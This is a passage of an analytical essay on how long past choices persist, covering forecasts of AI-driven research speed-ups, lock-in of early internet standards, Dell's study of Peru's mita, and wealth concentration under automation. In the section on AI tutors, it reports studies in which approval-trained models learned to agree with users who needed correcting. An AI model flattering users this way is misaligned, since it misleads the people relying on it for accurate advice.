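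Ten times that speed requires research effort to jump immediately by a factor of $10^{1/0.75} \approx 21.5$. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold in a decade, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises ten times faster. The total increase is roughly 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up AI research, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

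Research also needs laboratories and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by weighting thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%, and holding the physical inputs fixed. The first jump must then be 3.7 times larger and the later growth 43% faster. This brings the required increase to roughly 7,400-fold, which is still less than a thousandth of ten million.

But the result depends heavily on the form of the equation, which lets enough extra thinking make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which technology grows only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then yields growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% they count as a tenfold speed-up. That figure doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede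 that the case is no longer clear once it does. So the forecast depends mostly on how well thinking can replace waiting for results, and past data are little help there because nobody has ever combined so much thinking with so little waiting.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) approaches the limit differently. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time, even infinitely fast routine work makes science only ten times faster. A century of progress would then take ten years, which is the slow end of the estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. If routine work became only ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be $1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) \approx 5.3$, and the century would take 19 years.

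MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thought, learning and institutional schedules to stay slow while other things speed up. They compare the experience to living through the same changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. For the effect that lost 20% per generation, about 41% would be left at the end of that decade if technology drove the loss, and 91% if the replacement of people did.

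AI research has not reached the point where it would accelerate by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think the figure is rising. A shortage of computing power, data or human judgement could still weaken this feedback loop. The gap between 9% and 15% is evidence against an imminent explosion in AI capabilities, but only weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose conservative scenario does not depend on the loop.

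Forecasters in a pilot study described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave an 18% chance that, if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, six years of AI progress would happen in two. Their forecast was about progress in AI, which could be much faster than progress in medicine or energy.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) reached a far more extreme possibility from history alone. He fitted three periods of steady exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, the periods have these doubling times:

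| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| A possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown |

He got the last row by assuming that the next mode would outpace industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. If output drove the decay in the example, the effect would then halve in three to five weeks.

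This is a thin basis for a forecast, as Hanson partly acknowledges. One of his three past jumps is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which are different quantities. The same method gave dates of 1976 and 1996 for the next mode, both already past when he revised the paper in May 2000. Under his preferred model, if industry and the older economy were equally large in 2020, output should then have been growing at the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year, and doubling in about 12 or 13 years. The doubling that began in 1995 has taken more than 20. An alternative version, which adds the modes together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and fits somewhat better.

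Even so, growth has changed speed drastically at least twice, so it isn't safe to assume a constant speed either. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

### Why output might not follow

Several economists expect economic growth to stay within its familiar range for some time, even with very capable AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They grant that standard theory permits explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits it. But they argue that in practice it would require fast automation of the whole economy, consumers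 who keep spending on the automated goods, enough buyers and investment, no hugely destructive cyber incidents, and AI that automates research.

Most of these conditions concern how people behave rather than what AI systems can do. In slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sums up a similar view as "Adoption happens at human speed". He notes that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that adoption is growing fast but most firms use AI little or not at all. It finds small effects on productivity so far. Wall Street forecasts show no acceleration either, with US growth of 1.9–2.5% in 2027 (The Business Times, *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, 2026).

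Low growth today is weak evidence about a world with advanced AI, since these figures describe systems that cannot yet do most intellectual work. The sceptics' point about adoption is more likely to hold in that world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI could advance rapidly inside laboratories while the wider economy changes slowly. A rule about military chatbots becomes obsolete only when armies replace the chatbots, even if a laboratory has already built a better one. For most effects, the technology clock should therefore count replacements of technology in use, which could happen much more slowly than invention.

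Counting research output would be even more misleading. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes what Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan call a production-progress gap. The number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over a century, while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat, and AI may widen the gap. Ten times as many papers would hardly change an effect that depended on breakthroughs.

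### What a generation of AI systems would be

AI researchers also speak of generations, usually meaning successive models. Cunningham and colleagues define their feedback loop by how much a gain in one generation of models raises the capabilities of the next. These generations are much shorter than human ones, so applying a loss rate per human generation to them could be misleading. If a company released a new model every year and each release lost 20% of some trait, the half-life would be 3.1 years.

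The analogy with human generations fails because a generation combines events that can happen separately in AI. Parents die, children replace them, and the children learn imperfectly from their parents and others. Copying a model adds a new holder of its traits without loss, so a million copies need not bring decay. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability that a fixed share of computing power could run might grow about 25-fold a year, but this is population growth, not a fast succession of generations. Retraining changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model, which is more like what happened to the adults of Peri than like the birth of their children.

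A new model version is the closest equivalent to a human generation, but its developer can replace every copy on the same day and decide which data and written rules to reuse. When families pass on a language, each child either learns it or doesn't, and the losses average out across thousands of families. One company's decision can preserve a trait in a new model version completely or remove it everywhere, so there is no reason to expect a steady loss of 20% per version. Constitutions are a better comparison, because a few people can replace the whole document at once, and the chance of replacement depends on who those people are and what crisis they face.

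How long the Pentagon's choice about refusals lasts could depend on several of these timescales. If the choice exists only in a model's training, each new version could undo it. If it is also in the contract, it must survive a renewal after two years. If officers come to expect a machine that rarely refuses, they may ask for the same behaviour in every later system until they retire, several decades and perhaps dozens of model versions from now.

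## What lasted from the early design of the internet

The US Defense Department paid for the design of the internet, and on 1 January 1983 it made the computers on its research network switch to the new protocols (shared rules for exchanging data). That network had a few hundred computers, and by 2019 the internet had about a billion. A few people made the basic choices and extremely fast growth followed, much as might happen with advanced AI. Some of those choices still hold, and others disappeared within a few years.

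### Seven goals in order

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped lead the design work, ranked the designers' goals in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The network had to keep working when parts of it failed, support several types of service, and run over many kinds of existing network. Shared management by separate organisations, low cost and easy attachment of new computers came next, and accounting for who used what came last. Clark wrote that a different order would have produced an entirely different network, and that designers with commercial customers would have put accounting near the top and surviving failures near the bottom.

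The top goal led to a principle that Clark calls fate-sharing. Two computers that exchange data must keep track of which packets (small blocks of data) have arrived. In some networks the switches along the route store this record, so a broken switch can end the connection. The internet's designers stored it only in the two computers at the ends. If a switch between them fails, the connection continues once the packets take another route.

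To meet the second goal, the engineers split one protocol into two. They had first expected the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to serve every purpose. But TCP resends missing packets and holds back later ones until the gap is filled, which works well for files but badly for live speech, where a short silence does less harm than a delay. They therefore gave the Internet Protocol (IP) the simple job of carrying packets without guarantees, and TCP added reliability on top. A third protocol, UDP, gave programs almost direct access to IP's basic service.

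None of this was in the first proposal. Clark says the split and the emphasis on independent packets came from repeated building and testing before the designers set the standards. The list also omits security. In 2008, Clark put security first among the goals he proposed for a future network, and when he annotated the paper in 2013, he found its omission odd.

### A ruler for growth

The number of connected computers, or hosts, is a second way to measure how long these choices have lasted. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted 235 hosts in May 1982 and 562 in August 1983, which implies about 370 in January 1983 if growth was steady. He counted 727,000 in January 1992. Savetz (1994), in *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994*, continues the series to 1994. Later counts by the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit organisation, come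 from press reports. Computerworld's *Internet host numbers top 72 million* (2000) gives the count for 1998, and InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* (2005) gives the count for 2005. The last figure comes from Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system (DNS)* (2019).

| Date | Hosts | Doublings since January 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1983 | about 370 | 0 |
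| January 1992 | 727,000 | 10.9 |
| January 1994 | 2.2 million | 12.5 |
| End of 1998 | 43.2 million | 16.8 |
| January 2005 | 317.6 million | 19.7 |
| January 2019 | 1.01 billion | 21.4 |

Half the doublings came before 1992, when hardly anyone outside universities, laboratories and technology companies used the internet.

The series has a break in 1998, when the surveyors changed their method. By July 1997, many organisations were refusing to let them download lists of hosts, and the surveyors could read only 75% of the domains they found, according to Internet Systems Consortium's *About the Internet Domain Survey*. If the missing quarter of domains held a quarter of the hosts, the old count was too low by 0.4 of a doubling, which makes little difference here.

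Shared addresses matter more, because the survey counts addresses and many devices now sit behind a single one. Computerworld reported that Cisco, which makes network equipment, put the number of networked devices in 2017 at 18 billion. Using that figure would add about four doublings. The Internet Systems Consortium stopped the survey after January 2019 because it covered only the old address format and, according to the consortium's *Internet Domain Survey*, had become increasingly misleading. The figure of 21 doublings is therefore a minimum.

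### The 32-bit address

That old format, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them ($2^{32}$). Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, has said he thought this would be enough for a limited experiment. By 1990 the network was doubling every year. Huston recalls in *How We Measure* (2025) that engineers expected one important class of address blocks to run out in 1994.

Engineers delayed the shortage of IPv4 addresses by matching allocations more closely to what each network needed and by letting many devices share one address. In 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, settled on a successor with 128-bit addresses, now called IPv6. Huston describes it as essentially the same protocol with larger addresses. But a computer that has only IPv4 cannot talk directly to one that has only IPv6. Networks therefore have to run both, and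 none can safely switch off IPv4 until all of them have added IPv6.

A network that adds IPv6 pays for it immediately but gains little until others have done the same, and it can't save money by dropping IPv4. It can start sharing IPv4 addresses without waiting for other networks, though. In network address translation (NAT), a router gives each device in a home a private address, sends everything out under one public address, and keeps track of which device each reply belongs to. NAT made the move to IPv6 much less urgent. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011 and North America's in 2015, and the internet kept working.

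*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's visitors using IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. The latest figure, for October, is just under 51%, up from about 33% six years earlier (Engadget, *The internet needs IPv6 and so does your home network*). At that average pace, all of them would have IPv6 in the early 2040s. But the share was 49.56% in June 2025, and at the pace since then it would take about another 50 years.

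Other measurements are lower than Google's. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives 42% for April. APNIC, which allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its number of internet users, and that probably explains most of the gap. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, a post to a mailing list for African network operators, Bush (2026) objected that Google's figure reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 carries only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange point in Seattle. But exchange points miss a lot of traffic. A reader replied under APNIC's article that a video may cross an exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers from a copy stored inside their provider's network.

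Ford reports that IPv6 reaches 73% of users in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC explains that companies that invested heavily in IPv4 try to get the most out of those investments, while newer ones such as India's Reliance Jio find it cheaper to build on IPv6. So the internet's growth weakened IPv4 mainly by bringing in networks that had never invested in it.

Even these figures overstate IPv4's decline, because people with IPv6 can still reach IPv4 sites. After 43 years, about half of users also have IPv6, but almost everyone still needs IPv4.

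### Frozen transport and the way round it

NAT made it harder to introduce new transport protocols, an effect engineers call ossification. To match replies to devices, the router reads a port number in the TCP or UDP part of each packet. Many routers discard packets that use any other transport protocol, and some firewalls discard TCP packets with unfamiliar options. The IETF standardised a newer transport protocol, SCTP, in 2000, but applications on the public internet seldom use it on its own, partly for this reason. A better transport protocol would have required the owners of millions of routers and firewalls to upgrade them, and each owner had little to gain until the others upgraded too.

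Google found a way round this with QUIC, which it began testing in the early 2010s and which the IETF standardised in 2021. QUIC does much the same job as TCP but travels inside UDP packets, which most routers let through. It also encrypts almost all its control information, so equipment along the way can't read it and come to depend on its format. Google could try QUIC without anyone else's agreement because it owned a popular browser, Chrome, and some of the busiest websites. UDP was available because, decades earlier, the internet's designers had wanted to support a debugging tool and live speech.

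The layout of TCP's header has barely changed since 1981, but its congestion control, the rule that sets how fast a sender transmits, has changed repeatedly. Engineers rewrote it after the network became badly congested in the 1980s, Linux adopted a new version in 2006, and Google introduced another in 2016. Both ends of a connection and the equipment between them must read the header, whereas a sender can change its congestion control alone. The two parts belong to one protocol and went through the same growth, so neither age nor growth explains the difference.

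### Names, cookies and a law

Until the mid-1980s, one office in California kept an official table of every computer's name. The Domain Name System (DNS) replaced it with a tree of names. According to Lottor, DNS was introduced in about 1984 and took almost four years to reach the whole network, which grew from about 1,000 hosts to 28,000 in that time. The tree has a single root, the list of endings such as .com and the servers responsible for each. If two competing roots listed different servers for .com, the same web address could take two people to different sites, so nearly everyone has reason to use the root that others use.

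Control of the root has been much less stable than the root itself. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed it for years under government contracts, a role known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). In January 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the twelve other root servers to take their copy of the list from his computer instead of the government contractor's. They did, and the US government soon made him reverse it. Later that year a new non-profit, ICANN, took over the work under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which ended on 1 October 2016 without ordinary users noticing. Someone who fought for American control in 1998 would have secured it for 18 years, while the root is still in use.

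Cookies date from 1994. The web's basic protocol doesn't link one request to the next, so a shop's website couldn't tell that two clicks came from the same customer. Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, had the site send the browser a small piece of text to store and return with each later request. Advertisers then used cookies to follow people from site to site. Safari and Firefox now block most of that tracking. Google announced in 2020 that Chrome would too, but it postponed the change several times and dropped the plan in 2024. Chrome had about two thirds of the browser market, so Google could have ended this use of cookies for most people. But publishers and advertisers depended on it, and the British competition regulator worried that the change would strengthen Google's own advertising business.

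Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), US law does not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The rule is still in force after 30 years. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. Members of both parties have proposed repealing it. Congress could do so without coordinating with other countries, so the difficulty of global coordination doesn't explain the rule's survival. A more likely reason is that rich companies defend it while its critics disagree about whether services should remove more posts or fewer.

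### What disappeared

In the 1980s the government networks at the core of the internet were restricted to official business, research and education. The National Science Foundation, which ran the main backbone, closed it in April 1995, and private companies carried the traffic after that. One government could end the restriction without changing the software on every computer. Commercial traffic then ran on protocols whose designers had treated accounting as their lowest priority.

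The early leading firms lost their position even faster. Netscape released its browser in October 1994 and dominated the market within months. By November 1998 Microsoft had caught up, and Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL. Shared web standards made the companies built on them easier to replace, because users who switched browsers could still open the same pages.

The early internet was also physically spread out, with universities and companies running their own mail and web servers. Organisations moved their servers to a few large hosting companies one at a time, each for its own convenience, without any rule requiring it. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that these companies now drive much of the move to IPv6. Anyone may still run a server at home, but running one's own server has become much less common.

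Much of the open design also disappeared. Clark's fate-sharing required switches that held no essential record of a conversation. A NAT router does hold such a record, so conversations can break if it restarts. Outsiders also can't easily start a conversation with a device behind it. Engadget reports that when the research group CableLabs tested NAT run by internet providers in 2013, web browsing and Netflix worked, but direct Xbox connections failed if both players shared a public address. The 32-bit address survived partly because engineers gave up some of the open design. Keeping the address format would have been much harder if they had refused to store these records inside the network.

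The next table compares these features. Some starting dates are a matter of judgement, and host numbers between counts are estimated by assuming steady growth. The table excludes doublings after January 2019.

| Feature | Who could change it | Period | Years | Doublings of hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit addresses | All networks together | 1983 to now | 43 | at least 21 |
| Single naming root | Nearly everyone who looks up names | 1985 to now | 41 | at least 19 |
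| Cookies | Browser makers and websites | 1994 to now | 32 | at least 8 |
| Section 230 | US Congress and courts | 1996 to now | 30 | about 7 |
| US contract for the naming root | US government | 1998 to 2016 | 18 | 4 or 5 |
| Limits on commercial traffic | US government | 1983 to 1995 | 12 | about 14 |
| Netscape as an independent leader | Each user alone | 1994 to 1998 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The limits on commercial traffic lasted less than half as many years as cookies have, but through more doublings of the network (14 against 8), because they existed while it was small and growing fastest. If growth itself made early choices less likely to last, the limits should look more durable than cookies, but it was the limits that ended. For the internet, who had to agree to a change seems to explain more about what lasted than either years or doublings do.

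### Why shared interfaces last

An interface is the agreed form in which separate parts connect, such as an address format or a plug. Changing one can take much longer when more people must agree. As a toy example, suppose each network operator has an independent 50% chance of being ready to switch in any given year. One operator would wait two years on average. If ten operators must all be ready in the same year, the chance each year is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so the average wait is 1,024 years.

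If operators who are ready stay ready, as they do when they run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side, the average wait for all ten to be ready falls to just under five years. So the need to coordinate does not make an interface permanent. IPv6 adoption has been slow mainly because each operator had little reason to get ready. NAT was available, and most of the benefit comes only at the end of the transition.

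The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how such standards win in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Increasing returns here means that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. When the reason is that users want to connect with one another, economists speak of network effects. In a simple version of his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, which have $n_A$ and $n_B$ users so far. Half of them prefer A by a margin $g$ and half prefer B by the same margin, but everyone also gains $r$ for each existing user of the technology they choose. Someone who prefers B still chooses A if

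$$r\,(n_A - n_B) > g.$$

Each person follows their own taste until one technology's lead is larger than $g/r$, so until then the lead drifts like a running tally of coin tosses. After that everyone picks the leader, so the lead only grows. If a lead of ten is enough, one technology reaches it after 100 adopters on average ($10^2$), and each technology wins half the time. Early chance decides the outcome, and later growth makes it harder to reverse.

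The model measures time by the number of adopters, so a faster-growing network settles sooner. The US government's attempts to set network standards fit this. Its 1983 order to switch to TCP/IP applied to about 370 hosts and succeeded. From 1990 it required federal agencies to buy equipment that followed OSI, a rival set of international standards. By then the network had 313,000 hosts by Lottor's count, and agencies largely kept using TCP/IP until the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

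On this pattern, a procurement rule lasts if it sets an interface while few people are connected to it. The Pentagon's clause limiting how often a chatbot may refuse doesn't obviously do that. Another supplier's system can work alongside the chatbot whatever it refuses, so the Pentagon could change the rule in its next contract without anyone else's cooperation.

### The argument over QWERTY

Arthur's model allows the worse technology to win, and people have long disputed whether this happened with keyboards. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout, which dates from the 1870s, became standard by historical accident. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists were so much faster on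 the rival Dvorak layout that retraining them paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was poor. They found that the Navy study was badly designed and saw signs that August Dvorak, who held the patent, had been involved in it. A 1956 study for the US government had found no advantage in retraining. They also noted that QWERTY had beaten other layouts in a competitive market with public typing contests. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accepted that early events can decide which standard wins. But they argued that this shows a market failure only if people at the time knew of a better option, could have adopted it at a worthwhile cost, and still did not.

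The criticism of the Navy evidence is convincing, and it weakens QWERTY as an example of a bad choice that lasted. But the layout has still lasted about 150 years, so the dispute is mostly about how much its persistence matters. If standards last mainly when the alternatives are only slightly better, then an early choice between standards can persist for centuries without changing much of value.

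IPv4 is a harder case for both sides. IPv6 offered no new functions besides more addresses, and NAT served most people well, so it may have been sensible for each network to postpone the move. Part of the harm fell on people who might have built services that need direct connections between homes, and nobody can count the services they didn't build.

### How much one network can show

The internet's record is short. If the 32-bit address format had faced a constant hazard of 7% a year, it would still have had a 5% chance of lasting 43 years. Its survival alone therefore doesn't rule out a half-life as short as ten years, and is very weak evidence about whether anything similar could last for centuries.

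Even that calculation is too generous, because addresses and the naming root are famous partly because they survived. Other shared protocols fell out of use. The protocol that TCP/IP replaced in 1983 disappeared almost at once, and the web displaced Gopher, a popular system for browsing documents in the early 1990s, within a few years. Gopher's users could switch at different times, since the same computer could run both programs. A fairer test would take every protocol in use in some early year and count how many are still used.

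Clark's list is a partial substitute, because he wrote it in 1988, before the public web. His top three goals still describe the internet fairly well. The network still routes traffic around failures, programs can choose between types of service, and packets cross fibre and mobile networks that hardly existed then. Shared management has lasted, along with its faults. Clark complained in 1988 that operators had to set routing policies by hand, and in 2013 he wrote that they had not really got beyond that. Accounting never became part of the basic design. But Clark ranked these goals when the network had tens of thousands of hosts, so his list describes a design that had already succeeded.

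The comparison is also limited because the internet shows how early choices fare when one technology grows explosively inside a fairly stable society, whereas advanced AI could change the society too. While the number of internet hosts doubled at least 21 times, world output doubled roughly twice. Governments, courts and companies kept working much as before, and people upgraded equipment as office budgets allowed.

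## How effects are passed on, and what advanced AI would change

Economists call the means by which a past event still affects the present a transmission channel. Most older effects reached the present through families, governments and property laws, which the internet altered only slowly. Advanced AI could alter several channels at once and in different directions, so a forecast has to consider each one separately. For most channels, there is decent evidence on how they transmitted effects in the past, but little besides argument on what AI would do to them.

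### Parents, neighbours and AI advisers

Families and neighbours most likely passed on the mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon found in Africa, the attitudes to women's work in plough societies, and the languages of immigrants. Children learned these from people who lived nearby and mostly resembled their parents. AI tutors, advisers and companions would be another source, and their effect would depend on whose views they repeat.

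Suppose two communities differ in how common some belief is, and call the difference $d$. Children take a share $w$ of their beliefs from local people, a share $a$ from AI systems, and the rest from sources common to both communities, such as national schools and television. If the AI repeats the community's own beliefs in a fraction $m$ of cases and otherwise gives both communities the same view, the next generation's difference is

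$$d' = (w + a\,m)\,d.$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Where children's beliefs come from | Difference left after one generation | After five generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% local people, 20% national sources | 80% | 33% |
| 40% local people, 20% national sources, 40% an AI with the same views everywhere | 40% | 1% |
| 40% local people, 60% an AI that repeats the community's views | 100% | 100% |

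So AI tutors could make local differences disappear within a few generations or stop them from fading at all.

*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper on which values AI systems should have, gives some reason to expect AI that repeats people's existing views. It cites studies in which models trained on people's approval learned to agree with users even when the users needed correcting. People reward agreement more consistently than correction, so commercial competition also favors models that agree. Kazeev and Phan also say that developers could already train a model to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist or a devout religious traditionalist. A devout family whose children now have teachers at school who question the family's beliefs could then choose an AI tutor that always agrees with them.

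But a model that agrees with its user preserves the user's opinions, which may differ from the parents'. It would confirm the doubts of a teenager who has begun to question the family's religion. Agreeable AI might therefore slow changes of mind within a lifetime, like those of the adults of Peri, while widening the gap between parents and children.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to hold all models to a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let them adapt beyond that to local manners and legitimate differences in values. They give the example of a place where people treat bribes as an ordinary way of getting things done. A model that followed local preferences would help users make informal payments and get jobs for relatives, which would help the custom persist. A model that met the minimum standard would refuse, and the custom would lose some of its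 support.

The studies they cite cover how models answer and what people reward. They don't measure whether growing up with AI makes children resemble their parents more or less, which is what persistence through this channel depends on. If most children used the same few general-purpose models, local differences would probably fade faster. But any views those models had in common could then last as long as their developers kept them, and a study comparing places would not detect this.

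### Forced labour in the Andes

From 1573 to 1812, Spanish authorities made more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send one seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This labour draft, the mita, covered a single continuous region. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compared districts just inside the region's boundary with districts just outside.

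Much of the boundary follows a steep Andean precipice, where altitude and ethnic make-up also change abruptly. Dell therefore used only the stretch that crosses the mountains of southern Peru, where both are about the same on either side. Tax assessments from 1572, just before the draft began, show no significant difference in prosperity there. She then estimated

$$c = \alpha + \gamma\,M + \beta X + f(\text{location}) + \varepsilon,$$

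where $c$ is a measure of living standards today, $M$ is 1 for districts that sent men and 0 for the others, and $X$ holds controls such as altitude. The function $f$ absorbs anything that changes smoothly across the map, so $\gamma$ picks up only the jump at the boundary. The size of the jump depends somewhat on how $f$ describes location. The table gives her results for districts within 50 kilometres of the line.

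| Location measured by | Household consumption in 2001 | Stunted growth in children aged 6 to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latitude and longitude | 28% lower, but not distinguishable from zero | 8.7 points more common (marginally significant) |
| Distance to Potosí | 28% lower | 7.8 points more common |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% lower | 6.4 points more common |

Dell sums these up as about 25% lower consumption and a stunting rate about 6 percentage points higher, in a region where 40% of children are stunted. The stunting result is more secure because it comes from the heights of 100,446 children in 185 districts, whereas the consumption survey covers 1,013 households in only 52 districts.

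Migration accounts for part of the gap, though probably not most of it. More people move into the exempt districts, and some of them may be better off. To allow for this, Dell dropped the richest 4.8% of households in those districts, which shrank the consumption estimates by between a fifth and a third. People also fled the draft while it was in force. In 1689, 52.5% of the people in 14 exempt districts descended from families that the Spanish had assigned elsewhere, compared with 35% in 15 mita districts. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, differences between their descendants may explain some of today's gap.

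The rest seems to have reached the present in stages. Large landowners competed with the state for workers, so colonial policy kept haciendas, estates with their own resident workforce, out of the mita districts and protected communal land there. By one of Dell's estimates, a mita district had about 13 fewer haciendas in 1689 than a comparable exempt one. Soon after the draft ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles. Confiscations, rebellions and banditry followed. In the exempt districts, landowners had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied successfully for roads. Peru broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads remain, and people in the old mita districts are still more likely to be subsistence farmers.

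Dell hypothesizes that secure landowners led to more roads, and historical accounts support this. If this is right, the effect outlasted two of the things that passed it on. Someone who looked only at land ownership would have expected the effect to end with the haciendas.

### Rulers who need fewer people

In the same history, a state that demanded a great deal from its subjects still faced limits, partly because powerful people needed their labour. Spanish officials depended on local Indigenous leaders to round up the conscripts. They had to pay for journeys of up to 1,000 kilometres each way, and they feared wiping out the population that the mines relied on, as earlier Spanish mining had done in the Caribbean. Landowners who wanted the same workers kept some of them out of the state's reach. Dell concludes that these landowners protected people from a highly extractive state, even though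 they had no wish to make the masses prosperous.

Rulers with AI officials and robot soldiers would need far less from the people they rule. They would have little use for forced labour, so institutions like the mita would probably end sooner. But institutions that protect people may be lost too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Phil Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that a state whose robotic military needs no popular support could put down revolutions much more easily. They also discuss an argument that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to workers who could organise. If AI takes that power away, democracy may disappear too.

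Trammell and Patel do not think this must happen. People can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and AI might give many more people the means of destruction, such as engineered viruses. They argue that a society could, with some imagination, turn this destructive power into a lasting share of political power for everyone. They compare it to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and now takes deliberate exercise.

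A reader objected in a comment under the essay that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government would also have good reason to control or shrink a population that could blackmail it. This reply is convincing about weapons, but it doesn't show that elections and courts must fail. However, they too depend on officials and soldiers who will carry out their decisions.

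With advanced AI, the choices of whoever holds power would therefore probably last longer, and protections that rulers granted because they needed people would probably end sooner. This prediction is based on theory and on cases like Peru, since no state has yet run without large numbers of human staff. It also depends on AI systems obeying the rulers.

### Why fortunes used to disperse

Inherited wealth is the channel for which economists have made the most explicit prediction. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra machines are of little use without more workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated machines, the return on machines fell and wages rose.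 They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Heirs also squandered fortunes, and founders of new firms overtook old families.

A simplified model shows why wages matter so much. Let each heir's wealth be a share $b$ of the parent's wealth plus an amount $L$ saved from the heir's own wages:

$$W_{t+1} = b\,W_t + L.$$

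Take a family with 1,000 and a family with 100, and set $b$ at one half.

| Saved from wages in each generation | Ratio at the start | After one generation | After three generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing, and the richer family passes on 60% | 10 | 12 | 17 |

Wages tend to pull families back toward a common level of wealth, much as harbours helped the bombed Japanese cities return to their earlier size. Without wages, a wealth gap between families never closes by itself, and any difference in how much they save widens it.

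Trammell and Patel consider a fully automated economy, where capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute. Almost all income would then come from capital. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is now 0.42 for income, about 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In a fully automated economy, if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

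They expect it to keep rising, because the rich would probably still save more and have access to better investments. Private firms, which small savers can rarely invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Families could also set up trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and AI agents might be better than people at sticking to that policy.

Income gaps between countries might last longer too. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If machines replace the workers, poor countries would lose this advantage, and countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

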